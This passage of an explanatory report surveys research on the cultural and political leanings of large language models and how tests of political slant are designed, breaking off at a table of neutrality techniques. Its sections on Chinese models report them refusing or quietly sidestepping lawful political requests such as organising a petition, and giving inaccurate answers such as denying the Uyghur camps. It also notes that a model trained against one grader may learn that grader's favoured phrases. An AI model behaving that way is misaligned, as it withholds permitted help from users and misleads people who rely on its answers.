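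Their other main finding, that a model's answers vary with the wording of its instructions, weakens every study of this kind. When they rewrote the instructions in a friendly or a combative tone, one model moved by 2.4 units. A shift of that size could move the invented model to (2.9, 0.2), which is 1.0 from Northland and 2.5 from Southland, so a change of tone would be enough to change which country it seems closest to. In 42% of the combinations of model and question, the variation from wording and chance was larger than the differences between models. The general lean towards self-expression still holds because all ten models share it, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that one chatbot thinks like a Canadian and another like a Norwegian.

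*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) also compared models by country of origin. All of them matched the values of the United States most closely, "by a wide margin", which again suggests that shared training text influences a model's values more than its developer's country does.

Models can often reproduce values that are missing from their default answers. Tao and colleagues also asked the models to answer as someone from a particular country. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), this brought later GPT models' answers closer to the values of 71–81% of countries, though the Western default remained. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other recent models on 40 countries. The models were good at placing countries where recent surveys put them but poor at showing how each country's values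 had changed. Most people never tell a chatbot which country's values to apply, so they get the default answers.

### Votes at the United Nations

A test based on diplomacy gives a different picture. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Biases in Large Language Models*, told versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT to act as delegates to the United Nations General Assembly and vote on 5,602 resolutions from 1946 to 2012. They then compared the votes with those of 200 real delegations, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

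κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model and a delegation voted alike 70% of the time, and chance alone would give 60%, kappa would be 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

All four models agreed most with delegations from Latin America and from western and central Africa. The United States ranked 181st of 200 in agreement with Gemini, an American model. The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek agreed with China less often than chance would predict. So neither a Western worldview nor the developer's country explains the votes.

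The result probably reflects diplomacy more than values. A real delegate considers alliances and trade, while a model has little to go on except the resolution's wording. Many resolutions call for peace or development, and a model inclined to approve of such language would match the delegations that most often vote yes. Even Gemini's best matches mostly had a kappa between 0.2 and 0.35, so no model's votes closely matched any delegation's.

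### What a national average hides

Suppose a survey asks people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, whether abortion can be justified. In one country, half the people answer 1 and half answer 10. In another, half answer 5 and half answer 6. The average in both countries is 5.5. A model that always answers 5 or 6 is within half a point of both averages, but nobody in the first country gave either answer.

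A model that matches a country may be matching one class of people in it. Santurkar and colleagues found a lean towards the views of liberal, wealthy and educated Americans, so a model placed near the United States on the map may still give answers that most Americans wouldn't. Its answers may also be close to those of university graduates in Lagos or São Paulo. Researchers who compare a model only with national averages can't tell whether its values are Western or shared by educated city-dwellers everywhere.

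Unequal access to the internet makes the second possibility plausible. Johnson and colleagues cite figures from 2020–2021 showing that 98% of people in Northern Europe used the internet, compared with about 29% in Africa. The Africans who were online, and whose writing a crawler could therefore collect, were probably richer and better educated than those who were not.

Zhang and colleagues used the World Values Survey to compare women and men within countries, and found that all four models were slightly closer to women's answers. Another remedy is to compare the whole spread of answers instead of the average. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) does this for thirteen pairs of language and country. Because the pairs include English in Britain, Kenya and the United States, the design can also separate a country's values from those of its language.

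### How models describe 3,991 political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) looked for values in chatbots' descriptions of public figures. People do ask for such descriptions, while few ask a chatbot how proud it is of its nation. The study appeared first as a preprint and then, in 2026, in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. It had three steps.

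1. The researchers asked a model to tell them about a person, without mentioning values.
2. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".
3. They turned the ratings into numbers from 0 to 1 and averaged them over people with the same political label, such as support for the European Union.

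If a model's descriptions of three human-rights campaigners are rated neutral, positive and very positive, its score for that label is 0.75, the average of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The researchers covered 3,991 people, 61 labels and 19 models. They tested each model in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supports (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish).

Western models gave relatively favourable ratings to people associated with peace, human rights, equality and minority groups, and relatively critical ratings to those associated with nationalisation, protectionism or Marxism. Chinese models rated China's critics especially low. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest, with lower ratings for advocates of human rights and minorities. The table shows three narrower comparisons.

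| Comparison | The first group rates higher | The second group rates higher |
|---|---|---|
| US models in English, Chinese models in Chinese | Hong Kong opposition politicians, Chinese human-rights activists | Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders |
| Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok (both in English) | People linked to inclusion, equity and sustainability | People linked to national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance |
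| Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan (both in Chinese) | People linked to sustainability and disadvantaged groups | People linked to economic strategy and central planning |

The comparisons of Gemini with Grok and of Qwen with Wenxiaoyan are the best evidence that the company matters, because each pair shares a country and a language. Buyl and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the difference between the Chinese models. Baidu seems to build for the home market, while Alibaba wants Qwen to beat Western models in international rankings.

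The comparison between American and Chinese models is harder to interpret because both the country and the language differ. The regional averages have a milder form of the same problem, since not every model supports all six languages. Language clearly had its own effect. Answers in English, French and Spanish resembled one another, while answers in Russian were more critical of the West and answers in Chinese were more favorable to China's supporters.

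Each model also rated its own descriptions. If two models wrote the same paragraph about the whistleblower Edward Snowden, but one rated it positive and the other neutral, the results would show a difference in values where readers would see none. Using a single rater for all the descriptions would have avoided this.

The title also overstates the study's findings. Buyl and colleagues did not separately measure what the companies' owners or staff believe, and they did not try to identify causes. By their analysis, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled xAI's, and Meta's resembled Google's, which is not how the companies' reputations would suggest grouping them. The study does show that models differ in how warmly they describe the same people, and that these differences broadly follow the politics of the regions where developers work.

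Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, goes further in Dolan's (2026) *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, saying that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". That claim is too strong if people can agree that some descriptions are more one-sided than others, as they often can.

### One model, two languages

Language is the easiest of the four sources to isolate, because researchers can ask one model the same question in two languages. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about Chinese leaders and institutions in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers in translation, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions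 unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. The company and its country were the same in every pair, so neither can explain the difference.

The likely explanation is that the Chinese state supplies a good deal of the text. Waight and colleagues searched an open collection of Chinese web pages for passages from articles that the state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

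To test whether state-scripted news articles change a model's answers, researchers used them for extra pretraining of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. After training on only 6,400 of these articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

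The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government in the local language compared with English. The researchers repeated this comparison on the newest models available at publication, and the core result held. This correlation could have other causes, but the Llama experiment shows that state media can produce the effect.

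These findings make language less of a rival explanation than it seems. A chatbot asked a question in Chinese draws more heavily on Chinese text, so the effect of language largely depends on who writes the most in that language. In some languages that is a government, which can influence a foreign company's chatbot without passing any law that binds the company.

### What Chinese models refuse to answer

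Refusals to answer questions about Chinese politics depend much more on the developer's country than on the language of the question. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) put 145 such questions to nine models, 100 times each. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so general caution alone does not explain the Chinese models' refusals.

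Some answers were worse than refusals because users could mistake them for ordinary answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Another answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the system that blocks foreign websites.

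Chinese regulations require companies to restrict such content, which would explain the pattern, though Pan and Xu say their comparison can't prove it. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, came out before the rules took effect in August 2023, but its academic origins may be the real reason for its low rate. Refusal rates ranged from 10% to 60%, so whatever the law requires, much depends on the company.

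In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names in the requests. The table gives the share of English-language requests that models refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
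| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for instance, gave detailed advice on running a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. Chinese models refused 60% of requests for help with organising people, compared with 33% of requests for help with expressing an opinion. They refused more than half the requests to organise people in support of the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors cared more about collective action than about criticism.

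The US models' refusals are hard to explain by country of origin alone, because their developers have no obvious reason to protect the Chinese government. The models may treat organising in China as dangerous for the user, but the study does not test this.

Counting only open refusals understates how often Chinese models avoid political requests in Chinese. In Chinese, 23% of their political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the answers models do give. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI is part of a rival government, but hostility to Chinese companies would not easily explain the difference between languages, because the same model produced all of these answers.

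A company can sometimes remove these limits. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reports that an open DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model that researchers had trained on its output answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The information about the camps must have come from somewhere, and the later developer's choices determined whether users would see it.

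The four explanations suit different questions. Models express similar views on broad values, such as trust or the importance of religion, wherever they come from, as one would expect if they had all learned from the same writers. The developer's country best predicts which political questions a model will refuse to answer. Language strongly affects how favourably a model treats a government, and the company accounts for differences between models that share a country and language.

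### Fluent Indonesian and American advice

A chatbot can be fluent in a language without reflecting its speakers' outlook. The anthropologist Gareth Barkin, writing in Asia Times, describes a friend in Indonesia who asked ChatGPT in Indonesian about a family dispute. In grammatically perfect Indonesian, ChatGPT advised him to put his own preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries, although Indonesian families tend to value consensus and harmony.

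Barkin then tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the word *malu*. Dictionaries translate it as "shame", but anthropologists describe it as an awareness of one's place among other people, which a young person might feel when speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models mentioned this social side when Barkin asked for a definition, but when he used the word in a story about a problem, all three treated it as a private emotion and recommended building confidence. In the surveys, too, the models could describe a worldview that they did not apply.

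Johnson and colleagues contrast Australian suspicion of "tall poppies", people who stand out through success, with the American saying that the squeaky wheel gets the grease, meaning that people who speak up get attention. A model can translate both phrases correctly and still advise an Australian to draw attention to themselves, so knowing the vocabulary is not enough.

Barkin's evidence is one researcher's reading of a limited number of answers, and some Indonesians would welcome the advice his friend disliked. But larger studies have reached similar conclusions. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) tested six models made for Indian languages against nationally representative surveys and questions about local customs. These models matched Indian values no better than global models did, and sometimes worse. Durmus and colleagues found that translating a question into another language did not necessarily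 make the answer most similar to the opinions of that language's speakers.

These results seem to conflict with the strong effect of Chinese on answers about China's government. The difference may come from how much a language's speakers have written about a subject, and how uniformly. Chinese newspapers have printed the same official phrases about party congresses thousands of times, so a model learns them thoroughly. Indonesians have written much less about how to handle a quarrel with an uncle, at least in places a crawler can reach, and their advice varies. A model can therefore learn the grammar from Indonesian text and much of the advice from English text.

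The stories that Zhang and colleagues collected give this some support. The researchers asked the four models to finish stories about imaginary societies in 92 languages, then translated the results into English. For three of the models, the stories in southern African languages resembled one another and the English ones, perhaps because the models had been trained on so little text in those languages. The models did not favour English across all 92 languages, though, and translating everything into English may have removed some of the differences.

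### Models built by countries and communities

If foreign models bring foreign assumptions, a country may want a model of its own. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, says that a public system has to handle local history, religious beliefs and taboos to earn people's trust. It also has to know local law, because a tenant who asks about eviction and gets an answer based on another country's rules could lose her home. The argument from power adds a political reason, since citizens have more influence over a system that their own institutions run than over a company abroad.

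Buyl and colleagues think their findings may persuade governments to support home-grown models, especially where people speak languages with little text online. They prefer many models with different outlooks to a law requiring every model to be neutral. De Bie compares this to press freedom. Democracies do not require newspapers to be free of values, but they try to prevent one owner from controlling them all.

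A language model built in a country won't necessarily suit that country. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) reports cases of domestic models being significantly less accurate than foreign ones. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) notes that regional models tend to improve on local languages more than on local values. One reason is the cost of training a model from scratch. SEA-LION, for South-East Asia, and Kan-LLaMA, for the Indian language Kannada, both start from American models, according to Barkin, so they inherit most of what those models learned.

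Some developers have had more success giving a model a distinct outlook. A German-led group designed Teuken to reflect European values, and in Buyl and colleagues' study its French and Spanish answers stood out at the progressive end of the range. Jais and Silma, made for Arabic speakers, were at the opposite end. A model's worldview can therefore differ from the American default, but these results don't show that Europeans or Arabs would recognise it as theirs.

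The main objection is that a national model may only replace a foreign company's view with a government's. *Buy versus Build* observes that governments may see such models as a way to support "cultural continuity", particularly in schools and among the young. That could include teaching children their grandparents' songs, but also teaching them that their country has no dissidents. Uyghurs would gain nothing from a Chinese model that denies the internment camps exist. Even a model honestly designed to match the national average would leave out the half of a divided country that disagrees, and minorities would fare worse.

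Countries that adapt a foreign model may also take on another government's limits. Colville, Yang and colleagues warn of the "export of information control" through Chinese models in *Guided Intelligence*, a report funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. Liu and colleagues explain how this could happen. Every copy of a model carries any restrictions its developer built into it, whereas restrictions in the surrounding software stay with the original service. Later developers can remove some of the built-in restrictions, as the Uyghur example shows, but they would first have to know what to look for.

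The objection is weaker for models built by a language community, a university or an independent broadcaster, because no ministry controls their answers. It also depends on which other models people can use. An Indian who dislikes a government chatbot's answer can ask Gemini or DeepSeek the same question, so a national model adds to the views available to her. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, before its own chatbots had to comply with the new rules. Where a government both controls the local models and blocks foreign ones, few users can find out what the answers leave out.

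## How political slant is measured, and what the tests find

Testing a chatbot for slant requires choosing the questions, a way to score the answers, and a score that counts as neutral. These choices can reverse the result. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's model gave the most one-sided answers of six models in a *Washington Post* test and the most balanced texts of six models in a study of the Swedish election. Both results can be right because the tests measured different things.

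### Political quizzes

The Political Compass is an online quiz with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". People choose between strongly agreeing, agreeing, disagreeing and strongly disagreeing. The website weights and adds up their answers to place them on two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. The quiz's designers chose where to put zero on each scale. Stray and colleagues point out that researchers who give such quizzes to language models don't argue that zero is neutral.

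The quiz has no neutral option, which is a problem for testing chatbots because many won't pick a side. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier papers that had given the quiz to language models, 10 of which used instructions meant to force a choice. When they gave it to ten models without such instructions, three of the four OpenAI models tested never chose an option. Even the most compliant model failed to choose for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 of these unusable replies, 63% argued for both sides, so the quiz cannot score the kind of answer that people who want neutrality ask for.

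Forcing a choice can also exaggerate a lean. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 52% and "disagree" 48%. Researchers often set the software to always pick the most likely option so that results are repeatable, and the model then agrees in every run. If all 62 statements were near-ties that leaned in the same political direction, the model would score well away from the centre even though its probabilities were almost even.

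Small changes in wording also affect the results. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" the statements, it scored (−1.5, −1.9), slightly left and slightly libertarian. When they told it to "state" its opinion, it scored (−3.2, −4.4). The two scores are about 3 apart, farther than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the website's chart for the 2020 election. When the researchers asked for blog posts and opinion pieces instead of multiple-choice answers, GPT-3.5's answers changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 of the 62 statements and never the reverse.

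But both models that the researchers tested with the multiple-choice version stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the quiz on similar grounds, citing David Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on many questionnaires. A quiz is therefore reasonable evidence of which way a model leans, but poor evidence of how far. Quizzes can also help track change. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports on quizzes given to seven chatbots and concludes that only Grok had changed significantly in response to the shift in Washington's politics.

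### Ratings by readers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from xAI came second, although the company promotes them as unbiased. Raters saw no reliable slant in models from Google or DeepSeek.

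One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that abolition "promotes fairness" and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. People saw this reply as left-leaning, but saw no slant in a Google model's reply that gave strong arguments for both sides.

Zero in this method is the point at which the average rater sees no slant, so it depends on who the raters are. Suppose Republicans place an answer 0.4 points to the left and Democrats place it at zero. A panel split equally between them would average 0.2, while a panel that is three-quarters Democratic would average 0.1. In the actual study, Republicans saw more slant than Democrats. But Democrats also saw a leftward slant in the models of seven of the eight companies. This is the study's best evidence, because partisan resentment can't explain it.

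Ratings don't measure whether an answer is true. Hall accepts that an accurate statement may look slanted, and suspects that a chatbot may seem biased if it just announces that it will stick to the facts. Large surveys are also too expensive to repeat for every new model. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round covering the main models available by late summer 2025. People rated every model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, with Grok the furthest left. Stray and colleagues' more recent survey also found that default responses from four companies' models leaned liberal, but Grok's did not.

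### Counting the sides in an answer

The *Washington Post* used a simpler score in June 2026. It asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and one answer contained only right-leaning ones. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-only answers half the time.

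All of these percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions. If that was the number, Claude and Grok differ by one answer, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini differ by 22 answers. The gap between the extremes is therefore much more reliable than the order in the middle.

Counting the sides in an answer can't distinguish an even answer from one that gives five arguments for one side and a token sentence for the other. It also gives a chatbot credit for finding a second side to any question. When the *Post* asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy, and it is doubtful that this makes it the fairest of the six chatbots.

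### Matched requests from opposite sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether a model treats users with opposing politics alike. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and another in favour of Republican policy. The tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two replies are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It separately grades whether the replies acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses.

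Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as performing much like its earlier models on prompts about bias.

The comparison between companies was not quite equal because Anthropic ran Grok, Llama and its own models with their system prompts, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the result. GPT-5 might have done better with one, and Gemini came first without one.

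This method doesn't need a centre between left and right, because it counts equal treatment as neutral. But someone still has to decide which requests are opposites. A researcher could pair a defence of a $15 minimum wage with either a defence of the current minimum or a call to abolish the minimum wage, and a model might pass with one pair and fail with the other. Llama 4 scored 66%, so it failed about a third of the pairs, but the score doesn't show which side got the worse replies.

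The largest gap concerns questions from people who don't take a side. A model can write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax on request, and still recommend the tax to anyone who asks whether it is a good idea. This probably explains much of the difference between the Claude models' scores of about 95% here and the 43% of left-only answers in the *Post*'s test.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

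OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. An emotionally charged liberal version mentions "racist border militarization", and a charged conservative one says that the country "is being invaded". OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model grades the replies for five faults:

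- dismissing the user's view, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes;
- amplifying the slant of the question;
- presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own;
- stressing one side when the user did not ask for a one-sided account and several legitimate views exist;
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason.

The grader scores each reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, two older models, and says the GPT-5 models score about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

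Zero here means full compliance with OpenAI's own rules for its models, and the overall score combines faults that have different political effects. A chatbot that echoes every user's politics and one that argues for the left with everybody would both lose marks. The first would have no consistent slant, but it might harm public debate just as much.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate would be higher among political responses alone. If one response in 200 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 2% of political responses were biased. The evaluation leaves out web search, so it can't detect a slant that comes from the sources ChatGPT retrieves.

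Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for being proprietary and opaque and for using no human ratings. The charge of opacity fits OpenAI, which published only sample questions and a simplified version of its grading instructions. It is less fair to Anthropic, which released its prompts and grading instructions so others could rerun the test.

### Writing tasks and Swedish parties

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tests models with writing requests, which users make more often than they give chatbots quizzes. The researchers built the test before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. They took 97 proposals from three voting-advice websites, which match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They then combined each of the 107 proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, policy briefs and social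 media captions. Each request came in three versions: one treated the proposal as a good idea, one treated it as a bad idea, and one was meant to be neutral. This produced 24,717 requests for each of six models, or 148,302 in total.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text. A text with only supporting arguments scored +2, a mostly supportive one +1, a balanced or unclear one 0, a mostly opposed one −1 and one with only opposing arguments −2. The researchers left out refusals and averaged the rest. For example, on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts that scored +2, one that scored +1, 25 that scored 0, 17 that scored −1 and 20 that scored −2. Its position was therefore

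(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored +1.92 and the others averaged +0.79. Agreeing with the repeal is the conservative answer and agreeing with a third gender is the progressive one, so a general tendency to agree can't explain Grok's position on both. Grok also more strongly supported deporting people for minor offences and making health and school staff report undocumented migrants than the other models did.

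As in the tram example, opposite slants can cancel out, so a zero on this scale could come from 37 strongly worded texts on each side of a proposal. The "neutral" requests were also not entirely neutral. One example is a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which encourages an argument in favour. This may help explain why no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues.

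The researchers compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties using the positions on the voting-advice websites, which are scored from −2 (complete disagreement) to +2 (complete agreement), with no zero. A model's distance from a party is the average gap between their scores over 97 issues. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, at distances between 1.45 and 1.52. Grok was almost equally close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between any model's distances to different parties.

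Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presented the results as showing that only Grok stood apart. The contrast with Grok is well supported, but the claim that the other five are in the middle is weaker. A model that wrote a perfectly balanced text every time would score 0 on every issue. Its distance would be 1 from a party that always answered "agree" or "disagree", and 2 from a party that always answered "completely agree" or "completely disagree". It would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest answers, whichever side those answers favored. OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, so its distances may reflect how firmly the parties answered more than its own politics.

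### One reply, opposite verdicts

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to argue that the United States should keep the death penalty. The chatbot replies that the issue is complex and thoughtful people disagree, noting that supporters believe executions deter murder and opponents worry about wrongful convictions. When another user asks it to argue for abolition, it writes three persuasive paragraphs with evidence.

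A reader who sees only the reply about keeping the death penalty would probably find no slant in it. The Swedish method would score it 0, and the *Post*'s method would record it as giving both sides. But Anthropic's method compares the reply with the abolition essay and should find the pair uneven, because only one user got the requested argument.

Two graders using Anthropic's method can disagree about the same pair of replies. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, as graders, GPT-5 sometimes passed and Claude failed pairs in which one reply merely acknowledged that the issue was complex. The two graders differed most over Llama 4's replies.

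If the chatbot had instead written a forceful essay for each user, it would have passed Anthropic's test, but anyone who read only one of the essays would have called the chatbot slanted.

### Why tests of the same company disagree

The table compares three of the tests. The columns cover different versions of each company's models.

| Company | Pairs judged even-handed (Anthropic, 2025) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (*Washington Post*, 2026) | Issues on which at least half the texts were balanced (Sweden, 2026) |
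|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% | 77 of 107 |
| Google | 97% | 7% | 43 of 107 |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 43% | 31 of 107 |
| xAI | 96% | 40% | 9 of 107 |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | 70% | 11 of 107 |

Differences in scoring can explain some apparent contradictions. Grok passed nearly all of Anthropic's pairs but wrote mostly balanced texts on only nine Swedish issues. A chatbot that readily argues for whatever a user proposes would get both results, because it helps each side equally but rarely includes opposing arguments.

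OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile. The Swedish researchers used a version labelled "GPT Chat Latest", which may not behave like the GPT-5.5 that the *Post* tested. They also asked for speeches and articles in Swedish about Swedish proposals, while the *Post* asked about American disputes. Any of these differences could affect the results, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

What counts as left depends on the country. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an earlier study with a similar design found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that Swedish politics lies further to the left overall, so support for public healthcare that looks partisan in the United States might be unremarkable in Sweden.

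The version tested and the way researchers access it matter most for Grok. American raters placed it furthest left in 2025, but a year later, after xAI had repeatedly changed its instructions, Bruinsma and colleagues found it the most conservative on several issues. They sent the models single requests through a developer service, so their test could not capture the strong Republican lean in Grok's voting recommendations when it could search the web.

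Google's results are the most consistent. American raters, Anthropic's grader and the *Post*'s count all put its models at or near the balanced end. These methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence of balance than a high score on any one of them. But this finding applies only to American politics, since Gemini wrote balanced texts on fewer than half of the Swedish issues.

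### Every test chooses a midpoint

Changing the midpoint can change which model looks biased. On the proposal for a third legal gender, three Swedish parties scored +2, one scored −1 and four scored −2, an average of about −0.38. Measured from zero, Grok leaned against the proposal by 0.46, and the other five models leaned towards it by 0.83. Measured from the party average, Grok was only 0.08 away, while the others were 1.2 away.

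On that issue, Grok was the most politically typical model by one standard and a clear outlier among the models by another. Weighting parties by their votes would probably move the midpoint further towards opposition, because the Social Democrats, the largest party, oppose the proposal completely. But a midpoint based on the parties would also move whenever a party changed its position, so a chatbot could become slanted without changing its answers.

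Using public opinion as the baseline raises a similar problem. The Decoder notes that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which, according to Gallup, a majority of Americans have supported for decades. Even a reply that gives each side equal space leans slightly towards abolition when measured against that baseline.

Hall concludes that contested political questions have no "ground truth" against which to measure bias, and recommends comparing answers with one another. This is sound advice, because researchers can show that Grok's texts on migration are more conservative than Claude's without first deciding where neutrality lies. To show that either is neutral, they would have to defend a midpoint. A headline describing a chatbot as "in the middle" also depends on a midpoint, even if none is stated.

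### Models as judges

Anthropic, OpenAI and the Swedish researchers all used language models to score answers, because paying people to read so many would have cost too much. These graders may share the slant they are supposed to detect. If a grader learned from the same kind of text as the chatbot, the chatbot may use phrases that favour one side as plain description, and the grader may score them as neutral.

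Anthropic checked its grader against others and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The figures show that the models are consistent with each other, but both could be wrong in the same way. Hall reports that in his team's research, models' ratings of political slant often differed from those of ordinary Americans.

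A language model's reliability as a judge of political slant depends on what it has to decide. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to label whether texts agreed with a statement, and its labels matched human ones in at least 99% of cases. Deciding how partisan a text is seems to be much harder. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left news content and 2.0% of far-right content. The models also often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. A judge that treated left-wing views as centrist should have labelled those articles as right-leaning instead, so assuming that every judge leans left would not correct the scores.

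The Swedish labels are closer to the easier task, because the judge only had to decide how far a text supported a proposal. But Bruinsma and colleagues have not finished checking the judge's labels against those of human readers on a sample of 540 texts. If the judge made the same error with every model's texts, Grok's distance from the other models would remain, but every model's distance from the parties could change.

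OpenAI built its evaluation for training as well as testing. But a model trained to satisfy one grader may learn the phrases that grader rewards, such as "however" at the start of a sentence, without becoming fairer in the eyes of readers. A company could check for this by having a panel of people from both sides rate answers that it did not use in training.

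## Ways to approximate neutrality, and where it should give way to facts

A developer who finds that a chatbot is slanted still has to decide how it should answer instead. Suppose a user asks whether her city should cap rents. The chatbot could decline to answer, set out both sides, take a side and say so, or agree with whatever she already thinks. People have defended each option as a form of neutrality. Each has a drawback, and none works well when one side has its facts wrong.

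### Eight techniques and their costs

Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible, but they describe eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system, and one to the range of systems people can choose from.

| Technique | Applies to | What happens when she asks about rent caps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
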